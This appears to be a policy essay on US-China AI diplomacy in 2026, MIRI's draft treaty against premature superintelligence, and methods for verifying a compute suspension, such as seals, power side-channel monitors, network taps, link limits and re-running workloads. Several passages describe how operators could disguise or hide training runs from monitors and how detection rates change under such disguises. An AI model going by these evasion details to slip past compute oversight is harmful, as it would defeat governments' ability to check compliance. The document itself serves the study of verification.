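Earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have not worked reliably. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI channel would also depend on companies, because Washington can warn Beijing about an incident involving an American model only once it knows about the incident. OpenAI told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, but an official described that notice as voluntary.

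The channel could carry a warning that a model had escaped, but it would not limit anyone's training. The talks around it have avoided hardware, which such a limit would depend on. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the American side had taken export controls tied to national security "off the table" in the September trade talks. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) noted that China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention export controls. Sun had suggested in May that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

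Setting chips aside may be sensible for an incident channel, but negotiators of a compute agreement would have to count each country's chips and decide whether a member under a limit may keep buying more. If the United States promised to sell chips to China in return for compliance, it could threaten to stop the sales after a breach, but the threat would be weaker if it already refused to sell its best chips.

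A threat to cut off American chip supplies will also matter less to China as its own chips improve. The market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent. Bessent argues that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Both may be right, since market share does not measure quality and American rules keep the best foreign chips out of China.

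### What each government objects to

Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but opposes measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said China sees the main problem as an American "zero sum" approach that aims to widen the gap. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but its foreign ministry also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

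The US government suspects China of copying AI capabilities that it cannot yet develop itself. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. The Chinese government called the accusation "groundless".

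Trump has also ruled out slowing down. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

Trump fears that a pause would let China catch up, while Beijing fears limits that would keep it behind. Who is right depends on what the pause covers. A halt to the largest training runs might narrow the gap, because Chinese companies could still distil finished American models. A ban on adding chips would probably favour the country that already had more. Each government is therefore likely to prefer the type of pause that sets its rival back more.

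### What came out of Shenzhen

Bessent and He planned to meet again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They were due to discuss AI safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

On 16 November, days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Chinese companies could previously rent computing power in data centres abroad without importing any hardware. Bessent had pressed for tighter controls for months, and his department wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

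Like the rule, any compute agreement would have to address whether rented chips count towards the limit of the country that uses them or the country where they are located. The United States settled this for its own purposes by cutting off access. A treaty would need an answer that both governments accepted, or a member could move a forbidden run to another country's data centre.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

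Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying that the presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, the two governments have no shared definition of a "major" operation. The Europeans and Iran disagreed for months over what a suspension covered, even though they had a written text.

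Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations on AI, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". There is no public account of what Bessent and He settled in Shenzhen, or of whether their meeting counted as the dialogue session due by the end of November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### From a promise to a claim that inspectors can check

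The topics announced for Shenzhen did not include ways to verify a limit on training. IFP has recommended that the US government use the dialogue to prepare for verification and to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that supports international dialogue on AI safety. The paper discusses how the two countries might approach verification and argues that it would let each government make safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping its own.

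The paper examines how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

OpenAI's September pause would have needed much more detail to become a claim of that kind. An agreement would have to list the "most capable models" or define them by a threshold, and state which uses of them could continue. Inspectors would need the dates of the pause and access to records of what the chips did during it. The company would have to announce a restart in advance, so that a board could object while the chips were still idle.

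## A suspected breach under the draft superintelligence treaty

The governments that held talks in 2026 had no agreed text for a limit on training, but researchers had already drafted one. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most complete draft so far of a treaty that would limit compute. It has 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty would halt work towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades.

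The researchers call their numbers guesses, and no government has adopted the draft, but its deadlines, votes and penalties are specific enough to test on a case. Suppose one member suspects another of running 5,000 H100 chips in an undeclared building.

### What the draft forbids

The draft limits training and the chips that could be used to train secretly. The last column shows how long 5,000 H100s would need to reach each limit at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

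| Activity | Rule | Time on 5,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice | 1.4 hours |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring | Up to 6 days |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | 14 hours |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | 6 days |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at declared, monitored sites | Not applicable |

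The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict what scale of training produces a dangerous system, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

The chip limit backs up the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Even at high efficiency, sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every larger cluster and move it to a declared site. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

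The suspected building holds more than 300 times the permitted number of chips. It breaks the treaty whatever those chips computed, so the accuser only has to prove that they are there, though that may still be difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

### The first week

Two bodies would handle a suspected breach. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would make the decisions. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would coordinate inspections and propose technical rules. Other member countries would have no vote, although the council could invite some of them to its debates.

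The accuser first notifies the accused government, the director-general and the council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues halved that because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

Their worry is justified. If the operator began a training run when the complaint arrived, 5,000 H100s would reach about 85 per cent of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit before the explanation was due, and would pass it within another day. An operator who downloaded an existing model and trained it further would pass the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP in 14 hours, before the government had to acknowledge the complaint.

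Neither run would necessarily produce a dangerous system, since MIRI set the limits below the level at which it expected danger from 2025 algorithms. The same chips would need 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves some time for the procedure to work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need only three days. Its chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, so its owner could hardly hide it, but an owner who broke the treaty openly could finish before the council heard an explanation.

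The accused government might say that a company built the cluster without its knowledge, as South Korea's government said of its scientists' experiments. Article IV partly covers this defence. Ignorance might excuse the government, but once it discovers a training run above the limits, it must report and stop the run, which may resume only with the technical body's approval.

If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help. The council can share what it knows, order more documents from the technical body, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. Under Article X, the accuser can also request a challenge inspection as soon as there is credible information, so it need not wait five days if it fears that the chips will disappear.

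Once the council approves the inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave. They could stop anyone from driving away 5,000 chips, which fill more than 600 standard servers, but could not prevent the operator from sending a trained model out over the internet.

A case could therefore take as little as about a day, if the council approves an inspection as soon as the accuser asks. It could also go on indefinitely, because the draft sets deadlines for the accused but none for the council. The IAEA Board deferred its finding against Iran and took 22 months to make it, and nothing in Article XI would prevent a similar delay.

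### How an accused council member could block the case

Article X requires consensus in the council for a challenge inspection, and Article III does not exclude an accused member from the decision. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own building or protect a friendly government outside the council from one.

Article III also requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions. It does not define the word, but it probably covers both a finding of violation and the penalties that follow. If so, the identity of the accused matters at almost every step.

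| Step | Deadline | Accused outside the council | Accused is the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the suspected breach | 5 days | Must answer | Must answer |
| Approve an inspection | None | Both council members must agree | The accused can refuse |
| Admit inspectors | 24 hours after approval | Must open the site | Must open the site, if it agreed to the inspection |
| Find a violation and impose penalties | None | Both council members must agree | The accused can refuse |
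| Sabotage or force by another member | None | No vote needed | No vote needed |

Even after an inspection was approved, both the accused country and its accuser would have to accept the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of people whom members had approved in advance, which should prevent an argument over every name. A country could face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council agreed to change that limit.

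The technical body's decisions stand unless a council member vetoes them, whereas the council's own decisions need every member's support. In an emergency, the director-general can immediately lower the FLOP limits or the permitted cluster size for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. This power helps against a newly discovered training method, but it does not let the director-general send inspectors into a suspected building.

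Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no AI agreement can work without both powers and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. They expect other influential states to negotiate for seats. Under the consensus rule, each new seat would let another government block an inspection.

Another MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same deadlines but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, all members would elect the other ten, and a simple majority could approve an inspection. An accused council member could block an inspection only if seven others also withheld their support.

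The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI took the idea of challenge inspections, makes them even harder to block. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. It can therefore proceed even when governments on the council are doubtful or divided, whereas a single doubtful government can block an inspection under MIRI's November draft.

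A favourable vote does not help if nobody asks for an inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University, found that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. The Convention's rule would improve the MIRI draft, but a government that depends on the United States or China for trade or protection might still not request an inspection.

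### What remains after a refusal

After a refusal, the accuser would still have other sources of information. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run a verification effort based on its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learns. Engineers who report a hidden cluster would be entitled to protection from retaliation, and members would have to offer them asylum. A council member could therefore be privately certain of a breach even if the council had no official finding.

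The United States and China could also put pressure on each other. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either may withhold it. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could stop approving monitored training in China. This would hurt Chinese developers without requiring a council vote or military action, but it would not stop the hidden cluster, and China could do the same to American developers.

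If that failed, the accuser could turn to Article XII, which lets any member act alone, including by sabotage or bombing. The consensus rule therefore blocks the inspection, the mildest way to settle the facts, without blocking these attacks.

### Where a voluntary suspension would fit

Under Article XI, the council can respond to a violation in four ways. It can require extra monitoring or restrictions, order the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take what the draft calls Protective Actions. The article does not list an offer by the accused to switch off its chips, but the procedure allows for one at three points.

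The accused could make the offer in its explanation during the first five days. The case moves to the council only if the accuser asks, so an accuser satisfied with the offer could decide not to ask. Nobody would then record a breach or define what the accused had to stop. Another member could still file its own complaint.

Before any finding, the council could also include a suspension in the solution it recommends. That would give the suspension a written scope and an end date, though the accused would have no legal duty to comply. After a finding, the council could make the suspension binding.

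A member accused of a breach would have less to offer in negotiations than Iran did in 2003. Enrichment under inspection was lawful, so Iran could present a halt as a concession. An undeclared cluster of 5,000 H100s would be unlawful from the start, so a member that switched it off would be meeting only part of its existing obligations. An accuser that gave up an inspection in return would be making a concession to get compliance it was already owed.

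If the accused is the United States or China, it can use its seat on the council to block both the inspection and the finding. A voluntary offer to suspend may then be the most that other members can get from it through the procedure. Those members would need clear terms for a suspension, but the draft has none, including on whether a suspension keeps the complaint open, who checks it, or what must happen before a restart.

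Article IV contains two rules that could fill the gap. Under the first, a training run that a government discovers on its own territory may resume only with the technical body's approval. Under the second, if monitoring of declared runs reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can order a pause in one run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pauses in 2026, whereas under either rule an outside body would decide. However, a council member could veto the technical body's order.

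### Chips that inspectors cannot verify

Article VII comes closest to an automatic suspension. Operators of declared clusters must accept continuous checks on how their chips are used, by inspectors, cameras and other methods. If the technical body concludes that these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off.

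Article VII requires the chips to stop before any debate over the suspected breach, without proof of a forbidden run or a finding of a violation. The IAEA Board can also act on unresolved doubts, but the state's machines may run while the governors debate.

Iran benefited from delay, using its talks with the Europeans to finish a conversion plant. Under Article VII, an operator who stalled the inspectors would lose the use of its chips, so it would have good reason to produce its records quickly. In the case of the 5,000 H100s, the member could not keep the building running while it argued about how the chips had been used.

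The technical body can apply the rule only to chips whose location it knows, so the rule does not cover an undiscovered cluster. The United States or China could also veto applying the rule, because that is a decision of the technical body. The draft allows less physical access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence data centres, but less access usually means less assurance, and a lack of assurance is the condition for switching chips off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members may find unequal treatment unfair.

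### From sanctions to force

Protective Actions include cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. They must be necessary, proportionate, and a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in an emergency.

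Article II makes this condition easier to meet than it sounds, because it defines any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits in Article IV as an attempt to create superintelligence. Six days of training on 5,000 H100s could therefore count as such an attempt, even if the developer wanted a better translation program. The only remaining requirements for an airstrike would then be necessity and proportion.

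The draft limits how a member may use force. The member must publish a statement of its targets, its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It may not seek territory or a change of government, and it must limit harm to civilians. Other members agree not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

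Protective Actions must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the accused verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Suspension could therefore avert or end an attack if the accused member switched off its chips and let inspectors confirm it. An unverified promise to stop would be enough only if the attacker chose to believe it.

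Scher and colleagues argue that stating these measures openly makes them a better deterrent, and they cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But those strikes also stopped the IAEA's inspections of the bombed sites. An attack on a data centre might destroy the chips and the evidence of what they had computed, while a copy of the trained model survived elsewhere.

### Leaving the treaty

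A member that expected to lose its case could try to leave the treaty. Article XV allows withdrawal only if extraordinary events have endangered the country's supreme interests. It also requires 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the member must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions.

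These terms would avoid a weakness of the North Korean freeze, which left the fuel rods and the reprocessing plant in the country. A state that obeyed Article XV would withdraw without the means to build what the treaty forbids.

But a state that wanted to race for superintelligence would have no reason to hand over its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it withdrew. The United States would lose most of its AI industry by following the exit rules, so an American government would probably either stay or ignore them. The draft also does not specify whether a departing council member keeps its vote during the notice year, when the council must approve where that member's chips go.

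The commentary describes stronger measures that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Either measure would work without the accused member's consent. The switches would also let one government cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis, which may be why neither government would accept them.

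### Enforcement that does not wait for a vote

The "pause button" proposal would build as much enforcement as possible into the hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare proactive and reactive enforcement to tax collection, where an employer withholds tax before paying wages and the tax office later pursues anyone who underpaid. For compute, proactive enforcement means a chip with a tamper-proof cap on its FLOP, a chip that needs a licence to keep running, or a large cluster that shuts down automatically when it passes a threshold. Reactive enforcement means fines and the seizure of illegal chips.

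If the 5,000 H100s had such caps, the forbidden run would stop without anyone making an accusation or the council meeting. Governments would still have to agree on the cap and on who controls the licences, but they would do this before anyone was suspected of a breach. MIRI's draft includes a weaker version, remote switches that the council may use to disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. A council member accused of a breach could presumably block their use.

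Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to chips. A government planning to cheat would also look for older chips without caps. Hardware limits would therefore mainly restrict future chips and careless companies, and inspectors would still have to search for existing chips.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and propose three layers for an AI treaty. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, at a member's request, or when the data showed something unusual. Unusual compute use would automatically trigger a challenge, so no government would have to accuse another.

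In the suspected case, electricity data might reveal the building even if every neighbouring government was afraid to complain. But a trigger that only put the case before MIRI's council would change little, since the accused could still refuse the inspection. Inspectors would have to be sent automatically, or at least unless a vote stopped them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be. If every new factory with a large power supply set them off, members would soon stop taking them seriously.

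The same study found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. Neutral inspectors make it harder for the accused party to dismiss a finding as political. MIRI's draft aims for worldwide membership but gives much of the checking to American and Chinese officials, and each country could easily dismiss the other's reports. But neutral experts would be expensive to hire, because senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

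Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI" but doubts that better inspections would be enough. He expects inspectors to do well at the ten largest data centres, each a multi-billion-dollar investment, and much less well across the largest 100 or 1,000. At MIRI's price per chip, 5,000 H100s cost roughly $156 million, so the suspected building is among the smaller sites he worries about. Inspectors may also struggle to learn whether a company has switched off an important safety feature.

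He calls this the "last mile" problem. Inspectors can establish most facts about a programme and still miss the one governments disagree about, as happened over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He adds that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or seconds, in which case even a 24-hour inspection would come too late. He suggests that trusted AI systems might help with the auditing, but says nobody yet knows which risks this would work for.

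### Objections and MIRI's replies

Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. In the first, governments would issue joint declarations and share limited information. In the second, they would set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has moved towards the third, in which they would negotiate a ban on large runs and test ways to verify it.

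Another objection is that countries outside the treaty would continue developing AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that they could not get the chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly the whole supply chain, and the chips already outside the coalition would wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, while non-members would face import bans on their AI services. The team admits that a pause cannot remove the danger completely without worldwide coverage.

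That reply is convincing if a small country without its own chip industry commits the breach, but much less convincing if the United States or China does, because the coalition depends on those two governments to enforce the chip controls.

Because the draft leaves the chips in existence, some critics would object that a member could break out quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories might add a decade or more to the time a breakout would take. They chose to keep both because people benefit from existing AI systems, and because they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce would deter a breakout. Their argument depends on enforcement, which the consensus rule weakens against the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

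The treaty would also require governments to monitor data centres, interview researchers and ban some AI research, and an authoritarian state could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might put between one and ten people in control. This argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is coming soon. They also suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards, which are useful whatever one believes about superintelligence.

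In a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) pointed to further weaknesses. That draft set the chip limit at eight H100-equivalents. He said that verifying a ban on research looked hard and would become harder once AI systems did most of the research. He also feared that the American and Chinese governments might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors arrived to count their chips, and give the hidden chips to a secret project.

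The later draft allows 120 days for declaring clusters, which would give owners time to hide them. Scher and colleagues considered a faster schedule for the largest sites, with ten days to declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Inspectors could then start with the most dangerous clusters, but owners of smaller ones, such as the 5,000 H100s, would have longer to hide them.

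## What a compute suspension would have to cover, and how it could be checked

MIRI's draft treaty has no terms for a voluntary suspension, so a member that offered one would have to negotiate them during the dispute. "We will suspend AI training" could mean that one company stops one run, or that a whole country stops adding chips. Iran's first suspension was defined by site and its second by activity. In the year between them, Iran began testing its conversion plant. A board can avoid a similar gap by settling the scope before it accepts an offer.

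### Seven things a party could suspend

The table runs roughly from narrow to broad. It assumes that inspectors can already visit the party's declared data centres.

| What stops | What may lawfully continue | How visible a breach would be |
|---|---|---|
| One named training run | Every other run, even a very similar one | Low, because the chips stay busy |
| All runs above a compute threshold | Smaller runs, research, everyday use of finished models | Fairly high at declared sites with good records, low at hidden ones |
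| Reinforcement learning on existing models | Training new models, other kinds of fine-tuning | Low, because much of the work looks like everyday use |
| Research experiments | Training by approved methods, everyday use | Very low from the chips, better through the staff |
| AI systems doing AI research | Research by people, other uses of the same systems | Very low, because the chips and models are the ones in everyday use |
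| Installing new chips | All computing on chips already in place | High at declared sites, where inspectors can count |
| Making chips | All computing on existing chips | High, because few factories can make them |

A developer that promises to stop one run gives up little, since it can use the same chips for another run. Some of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had this weakness.

A threshold needs a definition of what counts towards it. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Chips can perform more operations per second when they calculate at lower precision. The draft therefore counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by changing formats.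 A suspension would also need a rule for adding up runs that build on one another.

A suspension of only reinforcement learning would be harder for inspectors to check than a ban on all changes to a model's parameters. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is also what it does for customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish this training from everyday use and from every other kind of fine-tuning. Under the broader ban, they would not need to distinguish between kinds of fine-tuning, but they would still have to tell training apart from everyday use.

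Research needs few chips or none, so inspectors would have to interview people as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI in the ways their draft forbids, few enough for interviews to be practical. They also propose a list of approved techniques for medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar technique in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research.

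A ban on training doesn't stop finished AI models from writing code for experiments or analysing the results. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control the use of models too, by more invasive means. Inspectors would need to know what the systems had been asked to do, and a company's research instructions are among its most valuable secrets.

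Limits on installing chips are much easier to check. The IAEA already requires nuclear facilities to list all their material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers an equivalent list of the hardware in a data centre, and rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority can demand it. A compute treaty would create such an authority. Scher and colleagues add that a broken chip should stay on the list until someone certifies its destruction, so that an owner can't write off chips and use them elsewhere.

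Halting chip production would be even more visible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and one firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. But a halt would hurt every chip buyer in the world, and it would not affect the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist, including any in the disputed building.

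### Two ways to divide the work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the checking of declared work from the search for undeclared work. Inspectors have to confirm that a data centre's records are true, that nothing else ran there, and that the country has no hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification:

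- security features inside AI chips
- network taps that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If fully built, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and using several would compensate for failures in any one of them. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many have not been put into practice. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress.

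Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: ensuring that known chips are not used to break the rules, registering new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. They consider the first two achievable with current means. This sounds more optimistic than Baker and colleagues' view, but it relies on cutting the power or halting production as a last resort if monitoring fails. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for undeclared chips is the most likely to fail, and they found that eight existing proposals paid more attention to controlling known chips.

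Baker and colleagues also suggest temporarily pausing a cluster as one response to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, investigate, and demand more intrusive checks. The pause would give them time to find out what happened.

### Chips switched off and sealed

A chip without power can't compute, so inspectors don't have to understand its software. They can count the chips against the register, watch the operator disconnect them, attach seals and install cameras. This requires no new technology; the IAEA used seals and cameras at Yongbyon in the 1990s.

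Seals make a restart visible, provided that inspectors check the cameras often enough, but they don't prevent one. A power meter could alert inspectors sooner. Sealing also stops all lawful work on the chips. The owner of one disputed building could accept that for months, but a country could hardly accept it for all its data centres.

### Resident inspectors and company staff

If the chips stay on, inspectors can still live near the site and visit daily. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can check that chips and cables have not moved, though they can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it.

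Staff may know about a breach of the suspension. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. A government that wanted to hide a project of that size would need many people to keep quiet. Regular private meetings with inspectors would give staff a chance to report a breach, and an agreed list of questions would limit what else they revealed.

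Nobody knows how reliable this would be. A government could restrict a forbidden project to a small group of loyal people, and the group could shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Power measurements and network taps

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agreement that restricts training but allows everyday use depends on telling the two apart on monitored chips. The paper used readings from the chips' own monitoring systems, and 59 of its 93 training workloads were disguised as something else. Because the operator controls the hardware that produces these readings, other researchers have measured electricity use from outside the chip.

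In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From this, their classifier distinguished AI training from everyday AI use and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models they had not used to build it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the chip doing its permitted work, then used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. In a day of test recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

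The result is impressive for one chip and a small model, but a data centre would be harder to monitor. At the same rate, 5,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 570 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together. Kimpson tested fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the method would detect reinforcement learning. The method also needs a complete recording of the permitted work, with no other work included. When the recording left out some permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. But the monitor could miss later training without any sign of trouble if the recording itself included training, so inspectors would have to control the recording themselves.

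A single meter on a building's power supply would be simpler to install. In many large training runs, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts, using only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with false alarms in one per cent of observations.

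They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one worked well, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used it. In small tests, an operator using this disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same training result. If that held at a larger scale, a run that takes 5,000 H100s six days would take them about 12 to 22 days, which would give inspectors more time.

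All of this evidence comes from simulated power data. The method also identifies training only by a regular cycle in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle could cause a false detection. The obvious next step is a trial at a working data centre.

Network taps could reveal more, because they record samples of the data itself. Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough version would require new designs for the hardware around the chips and perhaps millions of devices, one per chip. The operator would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key. Each side would worry that the other had built spying equipment into the taps. To guard against this, both could vet the same simple design and take apart a random sample of the taps.

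### Limits on links between chips

Scher and Thiergart think restricting the connections between groups of chips is especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without access to anyone's code.

The method works because training involves sending far more data than answering users does. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, and every group must send out an update of two bytes per parameter after each training step. Each update is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second. The same group answering users might produce 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, which would use less than half a per cent of the link.

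Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, so it could be ready sooner than most other technical methods. Training techniques that exchange less data would make the limit less effective. It also wouldn't restrict training inside a group. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, 128 H100s would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but 23 days to reach 10²³, the draft treaty's limit for further training of a finished model. Slow links would therefore support a suspension of very large runs better than a suspension of reinforcement learning.

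### Declared workloads re-run by inspectors

An operator can give inspectors a record of its work, and inspectors can repeat randomly chosen segments to see whether they get approximately the same results. They don't need to repeat much. If one per cent of the segments are false and a repeat always exposes a false one, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95 per cent for 300 checks.

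In practice a false record might go undetected, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for detecting false records among the unsolved problems. The inspectors also need computers that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply them so that the operator couldn't rig them, and the operator would control what data left the room. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

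Repeating the recorded work can't reveal work that the operator left out of the record. To find it, inspectors would compare the record with the power readings and count the chip-hours that remain unexplained. Suppose 5,000 H100s run for 30 days and the comparison leaves five per cent of the chip-hours unexplained. That is 180,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The inspectors could rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP at that site, but not one of 10²³.

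### Controls built into chips

Features built into chips could also help verify the work the chips do. One, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of each job. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on data that neither reveals to the other. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has piloted a version of this with Anthropic.

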